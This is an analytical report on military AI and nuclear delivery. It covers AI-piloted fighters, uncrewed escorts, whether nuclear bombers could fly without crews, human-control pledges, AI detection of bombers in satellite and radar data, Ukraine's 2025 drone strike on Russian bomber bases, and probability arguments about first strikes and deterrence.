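In those early flights, the software used simulated data about its target. In April 2026, it used a real infrared sensor to track and intercept a live T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights but doesn't give the number of failed attempts. Even if none failed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%. The US Air Force Test Pilot School also tested rules that keep the software within limits set by its users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

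The software has since moved from the one-off X-62A to ordinary fighters. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced in July that an AI agent was flying an F-16 fitted with a new control kit. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. The kit required no changes to the aircraft's core software, so the Air Force could probably fit it to other aircraft.

Some F-16s have been nuclear-capable, but DARPA describes the kit only as a tool for air combat research. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it. A nuclear bomber mostly follows a planned route, which autopilots can already do. The more important questions are whether it attacks only on a valid order and what it does if it loses contact, and success in a dogfight would not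 answer them.

### Uncrewed escorts

Collaborative combat aircraft are jet-powered drones that will carry weapons or sensors alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026, the US Air Force awarded contracts to build the first ones and supply their mission software (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). It now wants at least 500 by 2032, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026).

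One of these drones, the YFQ-44A, has fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target. In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force promises that the drones "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator will decide on every release. In the same announcement, General Dale White says that a drone can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if a person authorises the shot and the drone then carries out the steps. The narrower the parameters, the more control the person has. For example, permission to fire at one identified aircraft leaves the software far less choice than permission to fire at anything hostile in an area.

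These drones could help a nuclear bomber without carrying a nuclear weapon, by jamming radars or drawing fire. In TWZ's *B-21 Raider Future Insights From Global Strike Command's Top General*, General Stephen Davis, who commands America's bombers and land-based missiles, said that the Air Force would integrate them with fighters first. He also said that they lacked the range to accompany a bomber from the continental United States. He considered the B-21 a more logical partner than the older B-52, but had no firm plan to pair the drones with either.

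### What the Air Force has said about the B-21

The B-21 Raider is a stealth bomber that the United States is developing for nuclear and conventional missions. The U.S. Air Force's *B-21 Raider* fact sheet describes it as "designed to accommodate manned or unmanned operations" and lists a planned fleet of at least 100 aircraft.

The idea of flying the B-21 without a crew is more than a decade old. Defense-Aerospace quotes a 2015 Pentagon audit that lists "capable of manned and unmanned operations" as a requirement. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot*, interprets the same audit more cautiously, as saying that the Air Force wanted either an optionally piloted mode or a way to add one quickly. When TWZ asked Davis in January 2026 whether the bomber would still be optionally crewed, he called this "a future capability" and said the Air Force was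 planning for crewed flights.

The Air Force spent months deciding who should fill the B-21 bomber's second seat. In August 2025 Davis's predecessor, General Thomas Bussiere, recommended a crew of one pilot and one weapon systems officer, who would manage sensors, weapons and electronic warfare. Defense-Aerospace took this as a sign that AI would do much of the second pilot's work. It cited unnamed industry sources as evidence that the B-21 will have such software.

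On 9 July 2026 the U.S. Air Force chose a crew of two pilots for the B-21 Raider. *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement* attributes the choice to an analysis of the aircraft's "advanced capabilities" and its missions. It mentions neither AI nor uncrewed flight. The decision removes one reason to think that the B-21 depends on an AI co-pilot, but it does not show that the aircraft lacks one. Two pilots can take turns sleeping on missions that last more than a day, and software can also reduce their workload. The Air Force plans to base the first B-21s at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota in 2027.

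Officials have said much less about nuclear missions. Davis told TWZ that the bomber must be able to reach defended places to deliver nuclear weapons if the president orders it. In his answer about uncrewed flight, he did not say whether the bomber could fly nuclear missions without a crew. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Lieutenant General James Kowalski, speaking before the bomber had a name, expected it to be certified for nuclear weapons within two years of entering conventional service. He did not suggest that it would fly nuclear missions without a crew.

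In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then held Davis's current post, told Congress that he liked having a person in the loop, especially for nuclear missions. Popular Science's *What's So Scary About A Nuclear-Armed Drone?* concluded from an interview with an unnamed defence official that a nuclear-armed bomber would always have pilots aboard. Both suggest that American commanders have preferred crewed nuclear bombers, though this preference would be easier to change than a published rule.

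### Plans in Russia, China and France

Russia has been developing a stealth bomber called PAK DA for well over a decade. In 2012 Lieutenant General Anatoly Zhikharev, then commander of Russia's long-range bombers, said that the country might field an uncrewed bomber after 2040. That remark is too old and vague to be evidence of a current programme. Russia also has a large combat drone, the S-70 Okhotnik, intended to fly with the Su-57 fighter, but has not publicly given the drone a nuclear role.

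China is also developing a stealth bomber, which the US Department of Defense calls the H-20 and expects to carry nuclear weapons. China has released almost no details, so outsiders do not know whether the bomber will have an uncrewed mode. In November 2025 a publicity film from the Chinese air force showed its GJ-11 stealth drone flying with crewed fighters. The film is evidence that China is working on drone escorts, but viewers cannot tell from it how much of the flying was autonomous.

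The closest planned link between an uncrewed escort and a nuclear aircraft is in France. In 2024 France announced a stealth combat drone to accompany the F5 version of its Rafale fighter from about 2033. The F5 is also due to carry France's next nuclear missile, the ASN4G, from about 2035. The drone could help a Rafale get through air defences on a nuclear raid, but under the public plans the crewed Rafale would carry the missile.

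### The case for a nuclear bomber without a crew

The most practical argument for flying nuclear-capable aircraft without a crew is endurance. Crews get tired, but an uncrewed aircraft can stay in the air, away from its vulnerable airfield, for as long as its fuel, engines and other systems allow.

Suppose an air force wants to keep ten bombers on patrol at all times. Each crewed bomber flies for 24 hours, spends eight of those hours travelling to and from its patrol area, and then needs 24 hours on the ground. It is on patrol for 16 hours out of every 48, so the air force needs 30 bombers. An uncrewed bomber that flew for 72 hours and needed the same time on the ground would be on patrol for 64 hours out of every 96, so 15 would be enough.

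The saving would probably be smaller in practice because longer flights mean more maintenance. If each uncrewed bomber needed 72 hours on the ground, the air force would need 23 bombers. It would also need tankers to refuel them. The seven B-2 bombers that attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 flew for about 37 hours and refuelled several times. Removing a bomber's crew would not help much if the tankers still had crews or could not operate safely near the patrol area.

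Another argument for removing the pilots is that no crew could be killed or captured. Defense-Aerospace points out that losing a B-2 over Iran would have led to a complex rescue effort deep in hostile territory. But retired Lieutenant General Christopher Miller argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Manned, Unmanned on the Merits* that sparing the crew does not by itself justify removing the pilots. He would want the aircraft to do something it could not do with people aboard.

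His objection is stronger for nuclear missions than for conventional ones. A country might fly dozens of conventional raids in a war and lose crews on several of them. A nuclear raid would be extremely rare, and the danger to a few pilots would hardly affect a decision that could kill millions. An air force can also protect its crews by launching cruise missiles from outside the enemy's air defences.

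Supporters can also point out that bombers can be recalled. A bomber flying at 900 kilometres per hour takes six hours and 40 minutes to cover 6,000 kilometres, which would give leaders hours to learn that a warning was false. A ballistic missile covers that distance in about 25 minutes, and the United States cannot call it back. Recall is a real advantage over missiles, but crewed bombers offer it too, and neither kind of bomber can recall a bomb or an ordinary cruise missile after releasing it.

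*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on autonomy and nuclear stability, argues that a country that fears for its nuclear forces would be more willing to accept the risks of automation, including those of autonomous delivery platforms with greater endurance. A country that trusts its second-strike capability, such as the United States, has less to gain from automation. If this is right, the American preference for crewed aircraft is a poor guide to what other countries will do.

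### Lost links and false orders

An uncrewed bomber that relies on radio for its orders may lose the connection, so its designers would have to decide in advance what it should do then. If it returned home, an enemy could stop an authorised attack by jamming the signal. If it carried on, jamming or a simple fault could prevent it from receiving a recall order.

This is one form of what *A Stable Nuclear Future?* calls the "always-never dilemma". A nuclear force must always be able to carry out a valid order and must never attack without one. Measures that help with one requirement can make the other harder to meet.

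The two failures have different consequences. Suppose ten bombers each have a 90% chance of receiving any message. If they attack only after getting a final order, an average of nine will attack when told to, which is enough for terrible retaliation. If they attack unless recalled, there is only a 35% chance (0.9^10) that a recall reaches all ten. These figures assume that the connections fail independently, but a jammer might block all ten at once. Even so, returning by default is clearly safer. American bomber crews followed a similar rule in the Cold War, flying to a set point and turning back unless they received a valid order to continue.

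Crewed bombers therefore also depend on radio. After receiving its final order, an uncrewed bomber could fly on without a connection, as a cruise missile does, which weakens the argument about lost links. Crewed and uncrewed bombers still differ in how they can handle unexpected failures. In 2007, a software fault caused eight F-22 fighters to lose their navigation, part of their fuel systems and some communications as they crossed the international date line. Their pilots got back to Hawaii by following their tankers. An uncrewed aircraft could do this only if its designers had planned for such a failure and the software that handled it was still working.

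A false order would be worse than no order. Modern cryptography can make an order practically impossible to forge by guessing, so an attacker would be more likely to steal the keys, bribe someone with access or tamper with the software before take-off. Another risk is false navigation signals, which a bomber can guard against by checking satellite navigation against its own motion sensors and the stars, but this adds software that has to work correctly.

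### Capture and surety rules

Iran captured an American RQ-170 stealth drone in 2011. According to Popular Science, Iran probably jammed the drone's communications and fed it false coordinates, but American officials blamed a malfunction. In October 2024, a Russian fighter shot down a Russian S-70 drone over Ukraine, apparently because its operators had lost control of it. The wreckage fell in Ukrainian-held territory. Neither drone carried a nuclear weapon, but the two cases show that a country can lose an advanced uncrewed aircraft where its enemy can collect it.

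Aircraft with pilots carry this danger too. In 1966 an American B-52 collided with its tanker over Spain and lost four hydrogen bombs, one of which took months to recover from the sea. American nuclear bombs now have coded locks that make them hard for a thief to use, though the materials and design would still be valuable. As the official told Popular Science, a crew can choose where to land a damaged aircraft, and this probably makes capture less likely. But flying with nuclear weapons in peacetime would be risky with or without a crew, and the United States stopped doing it routinely in 1968.

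American surety rules are meant to prevent accidents, theft and unauthorised use. They normally require at least two authorised people to be present when anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, so that each can catch the other's mistakes or stop deliberate misuse. An uncrewed bomber would have nobody aboard to do either in flight.

An uncrewed bomber could still comply with the rules in principle. The F-35A, which the United States has certified for nuclear bombs, has one seat, so its pilot is alone with the weapon after take-off. Nuclear missiles have nobody aboard. Both rely mostly on locks, ground procedures and checks on orders. Designers of an uncrewed bomber would have to build in equivalent safeguards and prove that they worked in an aircraft that could fly for days, land and take off again, which nobody has publicly done.

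### Is a crew a source of judgement?

People who want a crew aboard often argue that a person might notice that something is wrong. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* recounts the best-known example. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles with the highest confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought the odds of a real attack were about even, but he correctly reported a malfunction.

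Petrov, however, was in a command centre, where his job was to assess the warning. A bomber crew's job is much narrower. Pilots can check that an order is authentic, but they cannot judge from the cockpit whether the president had good reason to give it. They may still notice a wrong target, a damaged weapon or a garbled recall. They could also refuse an order, though no air force plans on that.

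Crews also sometimes miss things they should notice. In August 2007 a B-52 crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana. Ground staff had loaded the wrong missiles, and human checks on the ground and in the aircraft failed to catch the mistake.

Software can make a crew less watchful. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* describes flight-simulator experiments in which people with very good but imperfect automation missed problems the system did not point out. They also followed its advice even when their training suggested the aircraft might be in danger. In 2003, American Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft after trusting incorrect signals from their automated radar system, although people made the final decision to fire. A B-21 with two pilots and persuasive decision software could have the same problem.

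Distrust can be just as poorly founded. The paper also cites a survey in which soldiers who directed air strikes tended to prefer aircraft with pilots aboard, because they thought those pilots had more at stake. There was no evidence that the pilots performed better, and other military personnel disputed the survey's findings. A general's discomfort with a nuclear drone is therefore weak evidence that the drone would be less safe than a piloted aircraft.

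The strongest reason to have a crew is to deal with failures that nobody has foreseen, like that of the F-22s. The decision to attack is the weakest reason, because the crew does not make it.

### Russia's Poseidon torpedo

Russia is already developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear weapon with very long endurance, though it travels underwater. President Vladimir Putin unveiled the huge nuclear-powered torpedo in 2018. In October 2025 he said that a submarine had released one in a test and that its reactor had started. No outsider has confirmed its performance. If it could travel 10,000 kilometres at 100 kilometres per hour, as some accounts suggest, the journey would take just over four days. Russia might be unable to recall it by radio during that time, even if the war had ended, so the people who decided to launch it could have no control over it for days. An uncrewed bomber could be designed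 to turn back.

### What promises of human control cover

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The table lists the main texts that bear on an uncrewed bomber.

| Text | Status | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Policy of the Biden administration | All actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision to start or end nuclear use |
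| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Statement of policy in law | AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out the president's decisions |
| US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Pentagon rule on autonomous weapons | Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | Political statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
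| UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Not legally binding | Nuclear command, control and communication systems that use AI |

None of these texts requires a crew aboard an aircraft. The US–China statement is the narrowest, because it covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. A president who personally ordered an uncrewed bomber to attack would satisfy it. The statement also does not define human control or provide a way to check whether either country complies.

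The American texts go further because they cover carrying out the decision as well as making it, but they don't specify which steps a person must perform. On a loose reading, an officer who sent the final order to an uncrewed bomber would have taken the necessary action. A stricter reading would require a person to release the weapon, perhaps over a live connection. That reading would be hard to apply to bombers alone, because nuclear missiles already fly to their targets with no human action after launch.

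In 2022, Britain and France joined the United States in a pledge similar to the one in the Nuclear Posture Review, but Russia has not joined. The United States and Russia both voted against the 2025 UN resolution, so the resolution is of limited use in predicting what the two largest nuclear powers will do.

UN talks in 2026 cover autonomous weapons in general. Government experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons are due to report to a review conference in November. Their draft covers weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention in those tasks. An uncrewed bomber that flew to coordinates chosen by a person might fall outside that description, and the convention was not written for nuclear weapons.

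Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons doesn't require a crew aboard, nor does a crew guarantee it. A silo-based missile carries no crew, but a president can decide whether to launch it. A bomber with two pilots could take off because a leader had accepted a computer's false warning without questioning it. The pilots would receive an authentic order and have no way of knowing how the leader had reached the decision.

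## AI used to find and attack nuclear-capable aircraft

A bomber, with or without a crew, has to survive on the ground before it can retaliate. Heavy bombers need long runways, whose locations are known, so an attacker can watch a short list of airfields instead of searching a whole country. Each parked bomber sits on flat concrete and has a distinctive outline tens of metres across.

After takeoff, a bomber flying at 900 kilometres per hour could reach any point in an area of about 440,000 square kilometres in the 25 minutes that a ballistic missile takes to cover 6,000 kilometres. That is roughly 500 times the area open to a mobile launcher. Radar can track most aircraft in flight, but only fighters or air-defence missiles could shoot the bomber down, and the attacker would have few of either over the bomber's own country.

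Bombers at dispersal airfields are harder to find than bombers at their home bases but easier to find than bombers in the air. If satellite pictures arrive four hours apart, a bomber could fly 3,600 kilometres between pictures, though it would still need a suitable runway to land on. In a country with 100 such runways, an attacker with old pictures might have to aim at all 100. Satellite cameras would often miss some of the runways. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that cloud or darkness would hide at least two of four American bomber and submarine bases for more than 90% of the year, though not from radar satellites.

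### How image models recognise aircraft

An aircraft detector draws a box around each object it identifies as an aircraft. One early system, described in *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020), found 92% of the aircraft in its test images, and 96% of the objects it identified as aircraft were aircraft. At a base with 100 aircraft, it would report about 96, of which 92 would be real. A count that accurate could show that half a bomber fleet had left, but it could not reliably show the departure of two bombers.

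Anyone searching for nuclear-capable bombers also needs to identify the type of each aircraft, because bombers share airfields with tankers and transport aircraft. *Hierarchical Fine-Grained Aerial Object Detection* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 30 types of aircraft, with nearly 52,000 labelled examples in satellite and aerial images. Many of the images come from MAR20, an older collection covering 20 types of military aircraft. Those types, listed in *Beyond Open Vocabulary* (2026), include Russia's Tu-95, Tu-160 and Tu-22 bombers and the American B-52 and B-1B.

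The benchmark's score is called mean average precision. For each aircraft type, the software ranks its boxes by confidence, highest first. The score is high if the correct boxes come first and few aircraft are missing from the list. A box counts as correct only if it names the right type and overlaps the true outline closely enough. A perfect detector would score 100%.

| Aircraft | Best score for naming the exact type |
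|---|---|
| All 30 types | 68.8% |
| Civil types | 34.1% |
| Military types | 86.1% |
| Bombers | 88.9% |

Scores for bombers may be high because their shapes differ from one another more than those of airliners do. The new method, which also trains the software on features such as wing shape and number of engines, did no better on bombers than the best older detector. The 88.9% score is not the share of bombers that the software finds. The test also did not measure how well the software works when a country is trying to deceive it.

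Russia has about 60 long-range bombers, so a few analysts could count them by eye. Software would be more useful for checking hundreds of possible dispersal airfields after every satellite pass.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with small explosive drones launched from inside Russia. *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’*, published by the Security Service of Ukraine, lists four bases (Belaya, Dyagilevo, Ivanovo and Olenya) and claims that the drones hit 41 aircraft, most of them beyond repair. The 41 include radar aircraft, tankers and a transport type as well as bombers. But in *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*, the agency says that it destroyed all 41 and that they made up a third of Russia's strategic air fleet.

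Other Ukrainian statements gave lower figures. President Volodymyr Zelensky said half of the 41 aircraft were too damaged to repair, according to Daily Sabah. CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* cites government sources who said "at least 13" were destroyed.

Estimates from outside Ukraine are lower than the official total. Two American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed around 10 (Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025)). *Ukraine deals blow to Russian strategic aviation* (2025), from the Polish research institute OSW, used videos and satellite images to confirm damage to 12 bombers (eight Tu-95MS and four Tu-22M3) and one transport aircraft. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports that open-source analysts counted 15 destroyed aircraft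 in satellite images and up to 23 in drone footage.

The type of evidence may explain part of the gap. A drone's camera can show that it reached an aircraft, but not whether mechanics could repair the damage. Smaller damage, such as a hole in a wing, may not be visible in satellite images that clearly show a burnt-out bomber. Ukraine also lists the Tu-160, Russia's newest bomber type, among the aircraft it hit, but the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* finds no evidence in images or video that the attack destroyed one.

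Later estimates of the fleet also suggest a smaller loss than Ukraine claimed. The Arms Control Association cites an estimate of 52 Tu-95MS bombers in May 2025, with "significant uncertainty". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists put the number at 45 in 2026, according to Kyrychevskyi's *Russia's arsenal of medium-range ballistic missiles Oreshnik is beginning to look significant*. The difference of seven matches the fall in Russia's long-range bomber fleet from about 67 to 60, or roughly a tenth. That total excludes the shorter-range Tu-22M3. German Major General Christian Freuding also put the damage at about 10% of the strategic bomber fleet, according to StratNews Global's *Germany Says Ukrainian Strike Damaged 10% Of Russia's Strategic Bombers*.

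Russia said that it had repelled the attack in three regions but that several aircraft had caught fire in Murmansk and Irkutsk (The Star's *Analysis-Satellite imagery shows Ukraine attack destroyed and damaged Russian bombers* (2025)). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drones Wipe Out 13 Russian Warplanes in Deep Strikes* reports that satellite images show wreckage at Olenya and Belaya, air bases in those two regions. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU dismisses Russian 'Spiderweb' operation claims as cover for battlefield failures* (2025), Russia's security services claimed in October 2025 that the operation had done no significant harm, but the satellite images make that hard to believe.

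### What AI contributed to the attack

The Security Service of Ukraine says the operation combined AI with manual control. It says some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, and that its best drone operators gathered at a control point to carry out the attack.

The evidence best supports human control. Janes, a defence intelligence company, judges that operators probably steered the drones manually as the drones neared their targets. It also identifies, in an image of the control software, a function for flying between pre-set points. Ordinary autopilots can do that without recognising anything, so the function doesn't show that the drones could find a bomber by themselves. The claim that AI took over after a lost signal is plausible, but it is based on the agency's own statement.

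Ukraine reportedly trained its software on old bombers in a museum at Poltava, which would be a sensible way to collect pictures of the right aircraft from every angle. Litnarovych's *Museum Bombers Reportedly Helped Ukraine Strike Russian Air Bases. Here's How* attributes the story to Clash Report and includes no confirmation from a named official.

Anyone could see the bombers in commercial satellite images, so Ukraine did not need AI to find them. The attack is strong evidence that parked bombers are vulnerable, but it reveals little about AI's ability to find nuclear weapons.

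### How much of Russia's deterrent was at risk

In Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine used cheap conventional drones to destroy aircraft that Russia could have used to deliver nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) warns that expensive equipment elsewhere could now also be vulnerable if it is left in the open and concentrated in a few places.

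The drones damaged Russia's second-strike capability much less than the pictures might suggest. Russia keeps most of its deployed strategic warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. The drones hit neither those missiles nor any missile submarines. Most of the bombers also survived. *Russia's May 2026 Nuclear Exercise* (Schneider, 2026) reports that Russia flew a nuclear-capable bomber patrol near NATO territory in June 2026.

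Using the bombers against Ukraine also made them easier targets. Freuding said the drones hit some aircraft while Russia was preparing them for attacks on Ukraine. A bomber that flies conventional raids has to keep returning to a base with fuel, weapons and mechanics, so it cannot stay hidden for long. The remaining bombers will be hard to replace. The Arms Control Association thinks the surviving Tu-95MS aircraft probably date from the mid-1980s, and Kristensen and colleagues report significant delays to Russia's bomber upgrades.

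Ukraine's method would be hard to extend to a splendid first strike. It relied on secret preparations by agents inside Russia, and an attacker would have to prepare similar operations at every bomber base without being discovered. Small drones would also do little against a missile in a hardened silo, and they could not reach a submerged submarine.

### Protecting bombers at their bases

The best-documented change in Russian basing is the dispersal of bombers to Belaya, Dyagilevo and Olenya during 2025. Ukraine attacked all three that June, along with other bases.

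Spreading bombers across more bases limits how many an attacker can reach at once. If a country divides its bombers equally among four bases, an attacker able to strike four bases can threaten every bomber. If the country uses 12 bases, the same attacker can threaten only a third of the bombers. But the country then has to guard 12 bases against drones, so each may have weaker defences.

Shelters could also help, because even a light roof hides an aircraft from a satellite camera and may stop a small drone. If 60 bombers shared 120 closed shelters, an attacker that could not tell which were full would waste half its weapons. None of this would protect a bomber from a nuclear warhead that landed on its base, so the bomber would still need enough warning to take off.

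The attack prompted General David Allvin, then head of the US Air Force, to ask how the United States would cope with a similar one. Air University's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber Warfare, and Emerging Threats to Nuclear Stability* summarises a 2025 thesis by Captain Connor Bergin, who recommends using deception and adding defences against drones and hypersonic weapons. Neither Allvin's question nor Bergin's proposals are evidence that American bombers have become safer.

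### Whether AI could expose stealth bombers in flight

A bomber that survives on the ground may still have to get through air defences. Stealth aircraft such as the American B-2 and B-21 have shapes and coatings that reflect little radar energy back to the transmitter. Radar energy spreads out on the way to the aircraft and again on the way back, so detection range varies with the fourth root of the reflection. If stealth cuts the reflection to one ten-thousandth, the detection range falls to a tenth.

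The same rule limits what better software can achieve. In the table, a radar that detects an ordinary bomber at 400 kilometres detects a stealth bomber only at 40. The figures ignore hills and the curve of the Earth, and they are illustrative because the bombers' real radar reflections are secret.

| Improvement in processing | Range against the stealth bomber | Extra warning at 900 km/h |
|---|---|---|
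| None | 40 km | None |
| 3 dB (signal half as strong) | 48 km | About 30 seconds |
| 10 dB (one tenth as strong) | 71 km | About 2 minutes |
| 40 dB (one ten-thousandth as strong) | 400 km | 24 minutes |

Machine learning could supply some of that improvement. A standard radar method reports a target when the echo from a small patch of sky exceeds the average from the surrounding patches by a set factor, chosen to keep the false-alarm rate constant. The method is less reliable where rain, waves or hills produce uneven echoes. A model trained on such echoes might predict them better and allow a lower threshold. It could also link several faint echoes that move at an aircraft's speed, which would help rule out birds.

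Air University's page also summarises research by Major Joseph Boben (2025), who concludes that AI can help air defences pick out stealth bombers from heavy clutter and noise. He also finds weaknesses, including the need for vast amounts of training data, which an enemy could corrupt. He thinks stealth will remain useful if the United States strictly controls what its aircraft reveal and develops ways to counter AI. The summary gives no detection ranges, so it doesn't show how much AI can help.

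Detecting a bomber is also easier than guiding a weapon to it. Stealth shaping works less well against long-wavelength radars, but these locate aircraft less precisely. With a wavelength of 2 metres and an antenna 20 metres wide, the radar beam is roughly 20 kilometres across at a range of 200 kilometres. A fighter pilot could use that to decide where to look, but a missile has to get much closer before its own small radar can take over. If that radar could detect an ordinary bomber from 20 kilometres, it would detect the stealth bomber in this example from only 2 kilometres. At a closing speed of 1 kilometre per second, the missile would have two seconds left to steer.

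Infrared sensors avoid part of this problem because they detect the aircraft's own heat, which only has to travel from the aircraft to the sensor. As with passive sonar, a single sensor gives a direction but usually no reliable distance. Two or more sensors can locate the aircraft by finding where their directions cross, and software could help match their faint detections. Clouds can still block the sensors' view, and the network would have to keep updating the aircraft's position until a weapon arrived.

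## Whether better detection weakens deterrence

A country can lose many of its nuclear weapons and still retaliate, so better sensors alone would not end deterrence. The argument that AI could do so has five premises:

1. AI makes hidden nuclear forces findable.
2. An attacker can find nearly all of them at once.
3. The attacker can destroy them before their owner fires them.
4. Few of the surviving missiles get past the attacker's defences.
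5. The attacker's leaders trust all this enough to strike, or to demand concessions by threatening to.

An attacker doesn't have to destroy every missile before launch if it can shoot down the rest. If it could reliably shoot down ten, for example, its first strike could leave ten intact.

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that technology is making nuclear weapons harder to hide and protect. It concludes that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think deterrence will probably hold, because an attacker would need to be confident of near-perfect results. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) accepts that a disarming strike has always been too expensive, but argues that a country with a large lead in AI could make the necessary hardware cheaply by the mid-2030s.

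### Can an attacker find hidden forces?

Lieber and Press base the first premise on sensors that are more varied, watch for longer and send data faster than those used in the 1991 Scud hunt. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center brief of their article, they also cite the US Navy's trailing of Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War and conclude that no way of basing nuclear weapons is inherently secure.

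Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, accepts the trend but thinks readers could overestimate it. The evidence on submarines dates from the Cold War, because current data are secret. The evidence on mobile launchers comes from a model of how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads, and Lieber and Press concede in a footnote that the results do not apply directly to countries as large as Russia and China. Sensors and software have improved since 2017, but public evidence still supports only the weaker claim that AI can narrow a search on land and modestly extend the range of sonar.

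However, an attacker might not need to find many hidden weapons. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that in peacetime most nuclear weapons sit in silos, garrisons, ports and airfields whose positions are known. Only the few submarines at sea would be hard to find. This helps an attacker only if the strike is a complete surprise, because a country that expected an attack would send out more submarines and launchers. Pimpale's argument also depends on radar and laser satellites finding the submarines, and both work poorly against a slow submarine at depth.

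### Can it find and destroy nearly all of them?

Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. That 95% has to cover every step. For example, a 98% chance of knowing where the launcher is, a 98% chance of reaching it in time and a 99% chance that the weapon works multiply to about 95%. On average five launchers survive, and the chance that the attacker destroys all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

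If the country instead had five submarines, and the attacker had a 90% chance of destroying each, the attacker would have a 59% chance of destroying all five. If the country had both forces, the attacker would have only about a 0.35% chance of destroying everything.

| Weapons to destroy | All destroyed, at 90% each | All destroyed, at 95% each | All destroyed, at 99% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
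| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 37% |

For a 90% chance of destroying all 100 launchers, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance against each.

These figures assume that each strike on a launcher succeeds or fails independently, which is unlikely. If a new kind of camouflage works against the attacker's software, it will probably protect many launchers at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a problem, in which case about 50 of the 100 launchers survive, and that otherwise the attack destroys them all. The attacker still destroys 95 launchers on average, but its chance of destroying all 100 rises from 0.6% to 90%.

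Shared failures can therefore make both a perfect strike and a disastrous one more likely. They also make the attacker's odds harder to estimate, because its enemy might not use the camouflage until a war starts.

Small arsenals are more exposed in either case, above all Britain's, because Britain guarantees only one missile submarine at sea. Britain's alliances give it some protection. Pimpale notes that NATO's promise of collective defence might force an attacker to disarm several countries at once, though it is unclear whether every ally would keep that promise.

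### Can it destroy them before they fire?

This premise is best supported for missiles in silos. Lieber and Press estimate that the chance of a warhead from an American submarine destroying a hardened silo rose from about 9% in 1985 to about 90% by 2017, because submarines could determine their own positions more accurately and missiles had better guidance.

If an attacker fired one such warhead at each of 200 silos, about 182 silos would survive at the 1985 odds and 20 at the 2017 odds. At the 2017 odds, two warheads per silo would leave two silos intact on average, and three would leave 0.2, if failures were independent. Ludvik explains that near misses used to limit the use of several warheads against one silo, because the explosion of one could destroy or deflect the next. More warheads can't make up for poor detection in the same way, because an attacker can't aim at a launcher it hasn't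 located.

A country under attack can still launch its silo-based missiles before the warheads land, a policy called launch on warning. Pimpale thinks an attacker could defeat this policy by firing missiles on low paths from submarines near the coast. The missiles could travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, while Pimpale estimates that leaders would need more than 15 to assess the warning and order a response. But if China can get an alert to a command centre within four minutes, as the US Department of Defense reports, its leaders would have about six minutes left to judge the warning. That is very little time, but a country could prepare its orders in advance.

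Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a cyberattack on command networks might buy the attacker time. However, the attacker could not test its malware on the real networks, because the test might look like the start of a first strike. Cutting off a country's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders.

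### Can missile defences stop the rest?

A first strike that missed a few missiles could still succeed if missile defence stopped the warheads launched in retaliation. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If five missiles survived with one warhead each, the United States could fire eight interceptors at each warhead and have about a 99% chance of stopping all five, assuming the interceptors failed independently.

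If each of the five warheads flew with nine decoys that the defence could not recognise, the 44 interceptors would face 50 objects, and the chance of stopping all five warheads would fall below 3%. If a single surviving submarine fired 80 warheads without decoys, the interceptors would stop about 24 on average, and about 56 would get through.

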